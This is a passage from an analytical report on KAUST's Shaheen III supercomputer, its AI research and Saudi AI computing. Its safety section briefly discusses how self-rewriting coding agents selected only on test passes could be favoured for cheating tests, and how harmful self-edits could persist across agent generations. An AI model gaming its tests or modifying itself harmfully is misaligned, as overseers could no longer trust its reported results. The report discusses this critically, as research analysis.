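The GPU partition reached 79 percent of its theoretical peak of 155.21 petaflop/s. In the test it solved about eight million equations, which takes about 46 minutes at the measured speed. The equations' coefficients alone filled 512 terabytes, or 182 gigabytes for each superchip. That is more than a Hopper GPU's own memory can hold, so the program must have kept some of them in the memory attached to the Grace CPUs. Nvidia designed the superchip for this kind of sharing, with a link between the two processors that carries 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as the usual connection between a CPU and a GPU.

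The partition drew 1.98 megawatts during the test, less than the much slower Shaheen II had needed. It achieved 62 gigaflops (billion operations per second) per watt, about 32 times Shaheen II's figure, and ranked 21st on the June 2026 edition of the Green500, the energy-efficiency list published by TOP500 (2026). The power figure is somewhat uncertain because KAUST's entry uses the least strict of the three permitted measurement methods, which lets an owner meter a sample of the nodes and scale up.

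However, HPL favours GPUs, and much of KAUST's research is more like a second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG). In HPCG each unknown depends only on its near neighbours, like the air in one box of a weather model. The processor does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed limits the result. Every machine is much slower on HPCG than on HPL. According to TOP500, the GPU partition reaches 1 percent of its HPL speed and the CPU partition 1.8 percent.

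On this test the GPUs' advantage over the CPU partition falls from 3.4 times to less than two. A climate scientist might spend months rewriting an old CPU program for that gain. The GPU partition should be far more attractive for AI. KAUST wants to use Shaheen III to train Arabic language models and to build a "digital twin" of the Arabian Peninsula, a simulation that links the atmosphere, the sea and the land. It planned to open the GPU partition to researchers in early 2026.

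The HPCG ranks in the table look better than the TOP500 ranks partly because fewer owners submit HPCG results. JUPITER in Germany and Microsoft's Eagle, fifth and seventh on the TOP500 list in June 2026, are missing from the HPCG ranking.

### The most powerful in the Middle East?

The GPU partition entered the TOP500 list in November 2025 as the second-highest new machine, behind SoftBank's CHIE-4 at number 17 (The Next Platform, 2025). By June 2026 the partition had fallen four places, although its speed had not changed.

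Shaheen III's GPU partition has probably slipped two more places since. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems on the November 2026 list, the fewest ever, and no change in the top ten. But ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reported that HANGANG, a new South Korean machine, had entered at number 12, and Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, put the American machine Lux at 14. ServerNews also counted 27 machines with at least 100 petaflop/s, up from 25 in June. If these two new machines account for the increase, the partition is now 24th.

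KAUST's claim to have the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East depends on counting machines by location rather than by owner. No machine ranked above Shaheen III in the June 2026 list was in the region. The Emirati company Core42, part of G42, owns Maximus-02, which ranked 18th with 156.1 petaflop/s, well ahead of Shaheen III, but Meuer and colleagues place it in Buffalo, in the United States. Dammam-7, the faster of Saudi Aramco's two machines on the HPCG ranking, has less than a fifth of the HPL speed of Shaheen III's GPU partition.

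A more serious problem is that companies rarely submit their AI clusters to the TOP500, because they have little to gain from tying up thousands of rented GPUs to solve linear equations. Microsoft said in early November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates and licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. By the American measure of processing performance, one Hopper GPU equals about 3.2 A100s, so Shaheen III's GPUs are equivalent to about 8,900 A100s. Microsoft therefore had more than twice KAUST's AI computing power in the neighbouring Emirates two weeks before KAUST announced that it was the regional leader.

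The comparison with Microsoft's chips does not prove KAUST wrong, because those chips may be spread over several sites, while a supercomputer is one machine on one fast network. Shaheen III can accurately be called the fastest machine in the Middle East on the TOP500 list. Calling it "the most powerful supercomputer in the Middle East" was doubtful for AI work even on the day of the announcement, and is more doubtful now that Washington has licensed larger clusters.

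### How long would it take to train a language model?

The 16-bit speed of the GPUs gives a better idea of the machine's value for AI than any ranking. Each one can in theory perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In practice GPUs spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40 percent of the theoretical speed is a good result. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. On that assumption, all 2,816 GPUs together would perform

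2,816 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 9.6 × 10²² operations a day,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, so Shaheen III could repeat the run in about nine days. The further training on text that turned Llama 2 into AceGPT would take about half an hour, if such a small job could use the whole machine efficiently. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, would take 208 days.

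These times assume that one team has every GPU and that nothing breaks. KAUST has to share the machine among its research groups, and a team with a quarter of it would need five weeks for the Llama 2 run and more than two years for the GPT-4 run. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for the largest Llama 3 model, nearly six times as many GPUs as Shaheen III has. Shaheen III is large enough for a university to train a respectable Arabic model from scratch or to adapt many existing ones, but it was already too small to compete with the leading AI companies when KAUST took ownership of it.

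## The generative AI centre and KAUST's place in Saudi AI, 2024 to 2026

KAUST founded its Center of Excellence for Generative AI in mid-2024, more than a year before it took ownership of Shaheen III's GPUs. The centre works on models that produce text, images, video or code. Its chair, Bernard Ghanem, mainly studies how computers can interpret video. The co-chair, Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a German computer scientist who has written about self-improving machines since 1987.

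### What KAUST planned

In its article on the centre's founding, KAUST called it one of the centrepieces of the kingdom's generative AI strategy. The article also cited an unattributed forecast that generative AI would make up 3 percent of Saudi GDP by 2030. The centre's GenAI Factory group, led by the computer scientist Peter Richtárik, develops general-purpose models and training methods. Four other groups adapt them to the Saudi state's research priorities.

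| National priority | Group leader | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | Xin Gao | Health applications with local impact |
| Sustainability and essential needs | Matthew McCabe | Mainly earth observation |
| Energy and industrial leadership | Magnus Rueping | Mainly chemical discovery |
| Economies of the future | Peter Wonka | Future cities and economies |

A sixth group, led by David Pugh, handles training and outreach. According to KAUST's *Center of Excellence for Generative AI* page, the group will build a platform that lets non-experts run the centre's models, and offer residencies at KAUST through partner organisations. It will also work with KAUST Academy, the university's training programme, to teach people elsewhere in the kingdom.

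Most of this is still a statement of intent. KAUST wrote that organisations had pledged to work with the centre but did not name them, and neither description gives a budget, a staff count or the number of people trained. The research is easier to judge because papers the centre pays for carry its funding number, 5940.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

One of those papers, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), has eight authors, all at KAUST, including Schmidhuber. It is about coding agents. A coding agent is a language model surrounded by ordinary software that lets it read and edit files and run programs. That software is also code, so the agent can edit it and produce a new version of itself.

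The idea goes back to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which described a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are impractical for a modern coding agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, used experiments instead. Their system starts with one agent that modifies its own code. It tests the new version on programming problems and adds every version that works to an archive. It then picks agents from the archive to modify next, favouring those with high scores.

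Wang and colleagues argue that a high score is a poor guide to which agent will have good descendants. Their method, HGM, judges an agent by its whole family, which they call a clade, a term from evolutionary biology. If *S* is the number of tests that an agent and all its descendants have passed, and *F* the number they have failed, the agent's estimated value is

*S* / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose one agent has passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants 20 of 50. Its value is 26/60, or 43 percent. Another agent has passed 4 of 10, but its descendants have passed 30 of 50, so its value is 34/60, or 57 percent. HGM would favour the second for producing new agents, although it passed fewer tests itself.

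HGM chooses agents by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a range around that agent's estimated value, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The range is wider when the agent's family has had fewer tests, so a little-tested agent can be chosen over one with a higher estimate. HGM also limits how fast the archive grows, adding an agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A run of 800 tests therefore produces about 55 agents. Earlier methods tested every new agent on a batch of problems straight away, while HGM can abandon a bad one after a few failures.

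Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent-breeding system could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it knew the true value of every family. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, and it applies to the true values, not HGM's estimates. It explains why they chose this measure but does not guarantee that HGM works well.

In experiments on 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software, HGM's estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with how well an agent's best descendant later did, compared with 0.28 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimates. Those figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the gap narrows to 0.51 against 0.41.

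The starting agent solved 40 percent of the 60 problems. After 800 tests, HGM's best agent solved 56.7 percent (34 problems) and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3 percent (32), a difference that could easily be luck. The saving in computing time is more convincing. HGM used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, HGM used 347 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 2,385. Some of that saving comes from running many tests in parallel rather than from the new way of choosing parents.

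"Human-level" development of coding agents, in the paper's subtitle, means that HGM designs agents as well as people do, not that the agents program as well as people. To test this, the team ran 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, then tried the winning agent on 207 unseen problems from a related set. It solved 83 (40.1 percent), while SWE-agent, the leading human design, solved 82 (39.6 percent) with the same language model. The starting agent had solved 72, so HGM closed the gap with the human design without human help.

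Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), an outside group, have since repeated part of the work in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. They tested HGM against their own method, which lets an agent learn from comparing several attempts instead of from a single failure. They used a newer Chinese model, Qwen3.6, and only 200 tests. HGM raised its agent's score from 68.3 to 73.3 percent on the SWE-bench problems and from 50.8 to 77.9 percent on Polyglot. Their own method reached 78.3 and 93.2 percent.

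The gains did not always carry over. When Liu and colleagues tested the agent that HGM had developed on Polyglot on harder problems from SWE-bench Pro, its score fell from 16.7 to 13.3 percent. An agent developed on SWE-bench did transfer well to other language models, raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45 to 70 percent. Liu and colleagues have an interest in HGM coming second, but they started both methods from the same agent and gave them the same number of tests. Their results support the claim that HGM improves agents but cast doubt on whether it always finds general programming skills.

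HGM has no known connection to Shaheen III. The first version appeared in October 2025, before KAUST opened the GPU partition to researchers, and the SWE-bench experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which KAUST could not run on its own machines. With an open model, though, the work would fit easily on Shaheen III. Liu and colleagues needed eight H100s for 93 hours to run HGM on SWE-bench, about the same as two of Shaheen III's 704 GPU nodes for four days.

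### A video model that imitates a computer

Wenyi Wang, Mingchen Zhuge and Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the HGM paper, also worked on a much more speculative project with Meta. In *Neural Computers*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask whether a neural network could replace the processor, memory and screen of an ordinary computer. KAUST's generative AI centre helped fund the work, as did a joint centre of KAUST and SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority.

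The team started with Wan2.1, a Chinese model that generates video, and trained it on recordings of computer screens. At each step the network combines its internal state *h*, the current picture *x* and the user's input *u*, and then predicts the next picture:

*h_t* = *F*(*h_{t−1}*, *x_t*, *u_t*),  *x_{t+1}* ~ *G*(*h_t*).

*F* updates the state and *G* draws the picture. There is no operating system underneath, so if a user types a command to list files, the network has to produce a plausible picture of the list from what it has learned.

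One version imitates a command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions. Its main training set was about 824,000 clips of real sessions, totalling 1,100 hours. The network learned to draw readable text and follow common actions such as scrolling, but it could not calculate reliably. It answered 4 percent of a set of symbolic problems correctly, and more explicit prompts raised that to 83 percent. Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the network is good at drawing what a prompt describes but is not really reasoning.

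The system needs so much help with calculation that it is still far from being a computer. The clips last only about five seconds, and the tests play back recorded inputs, so nobody has yet used the system interactively. The team acknowledges these limits and calls the work an initial step. The proposal is interesting mostly if later networks can keep their state accurate for hours, and these experiments give little reason to expect that they will.

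Training the command-line versions took about 22,000 H100-hours. All of Shaheen III's GPUs could do that in about eight hours if they ran the job as efficiently. It is unclear whose GPUs the team used, but they were more likely Meta's, because KAUST's had only just become available when the paper came out in April 2026.

KAUST pursued research that could run on someone else's hardware while it waited for American chips, but the wait may not be why. Schmidhuber had been working on self-modifying programs for decades before the United States restricted any AI chip, and academics everywhere use commercial models and collaborate with companies that have more GPUs.

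### Safety

KAUST's plan for the centre included a trustworthiness team, which would set standards for deploying AI reliably and safely. Ghanem had relevant experience, and KAUST's *Bernard Ghanem* profile lists robustness and certification among his interests. A robust model still gives the right answer when someone alters the input slightly, and certification means proving that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer.

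Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that rewrites itself "may eventually change in unexpected ways", and they ran their experiments in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent cannot affect other systems. Liu and colleagues also used a sandbox, and warn that a harmful edit can persist in an agent's descendants.

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do during an experiment, but it does not affect how the agent changes. HGM rewards only passing tests, so it would also favour an agent that had found a way to cheat. On Polyglot the agents could not see the private tests, which makes cheating harder. Wang and colleagues argue that studying self-modification now, under controlled conditions, will help people design safer systems later. This is reasonable, but their main experiments measured scores and computing time, not whether the changes were safe. They have also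 published the code, which others can run with weaker isolation or none.

### The GPU partition in 2026

In September 2023, Lee still expected the GPU partition to be working in 2024 (*HPC AI Activities at KAUST and the Middle East*). After the handover, KAUST promised researchers access from early 2026. The Technology Express reported that, besides Arabic models and the simulation of the Arabian Peninsula, the planned uses included forecasting extreme weather, routing ships, preparing for oil spills and monitoring wildlife from images.

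It is hard to tell how much of this has happened. The KAUST Supercomputing Laboratory advertised a series of AI workshops in January 2026, but they taught people to use Ibex, a separate and older cluster, so newcomers to AI at KAUST were evidently still starting there. In February the laboratory hosted an online talk by Giuseppe Fiameni of Nvidia on training language models with 8-bit numbers, and eventually 4-bit ones, instead of the usual 16-bit. Shaheen III's Hopper GPUs can do 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed, so a team that mastered the method could do considerably more training on them. The GPUs have no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia introduced with the next generation.

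KAUST's *Saudi HPC/AI Conference 2026* (2026) notice scheduled the year's main gathering of Saudi supercomputer users for 26 to 28 October. The theme was the role of computing in the four national priorities that the generative AI centre also serves. Arab News' *KAUST's 13th Saudi HPC/AI Conference* (2026), published a month later, is a sponsored article whose headline presents computing power as central to the kingdom's research agenda. Because the article is promotional, the number of GPU-hours used or papers produced would be a better measure of computing's importance to research. Lee reported usage figures of this kind for Shaheen II, which had served 1,467 users and supplied 7.4 billion core-hours.

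### Humain, SDAIA and Aramco

KAUST is no longer the obvious place in Saudi Arabia to find large numbers of AI chips. Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, already had US permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. In October 2026 it expanded its agreement with Nvidia by another 84 megawatts of computing capacity (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The GPU partition of KAUST's Shaheen III drew just under 2 megawatts in its speed test, so the expansion alone is about 42 times as large by power. Assuming each GPU and its share of the supporting equipment use roughly 2 kilowatts, 84 megawatts would run about 40,000 GPUs, compared with KAUST's 2,816.

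Those are plans, and 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. The remaining 34 would still be 17 times what KAUST has. It is unclear how many chips Humain has installed, but some are working. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported at the end of August that systems with MI355X GPUs from AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, were serving Humain's customers. AMD and Humain have also announced an investment of up to $10 billion in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Buying from AMD gives Humain a second supplier, but US export rules cover AMD's chips too.

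Humain has also moved into Arabic language models, KAUST's old speciality. At the Leap technology fair in Riyadh in 2026 it presented humain-m3, an Arabic model with 428 billion parameters, which Middle East AI News described as the product of a partnership with the Chinese developer MiniMax. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only part of its network on each piece of text and needs less computing power than its size suggests. It was trained on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic, over 50 times as many as AceGPT, and had the highest average score of the leading models that Humain tested on seven Arabic benchmarks. Humain plans to release it for anyone to download.

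In 2023 people at KAUST feared that working with Chinese researchers, on projects such as the 13-billion-parameter AceGPT, could cost the university its American chips. Yet three years later Humain, a state company with a far larger American chip licence than KAUST's, publicly announced a far larger model with the Chinese company MiniMax. American officials may have been less worried about such partnerships than KAUST had assumed, or Humain may have kept the work off its licensed chips. It is unclear where the model was trained. If Humain supplied MiniMax with significant computing power in Saudi Arabia, a similar project could now be restricted by the American rule of November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

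SDAIA both competes with KAUST and sponsors it. It developed ALLaM, the Saudi model that followed AceGPT, and shares with KAUST the research centre that helped fund *Neural Computers*. Saudi Aramco, which planned the KAUST campus, has its own supercomputers and does not need the university's for routine work.

Humain is so far ahead in chips that KAUST's main contribution is people and published research. Humain earns money by renting out its data centres, whereas KAUST can give a student two nodes for four days to try an idea that will probably fail. Wang and colleagues published their method and code in enough detail for a rival group to run the program and outperform it. KAUST also has staff who have spent years keeping large machines running. Saber Feki, who led the deployment of Shaheen III, worked with his colleagues and the software company CIQ to train and certify Saudi engineers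 in AI and supercomputing. Humain and Aramco will need such engineers whichever country's chips they buy.
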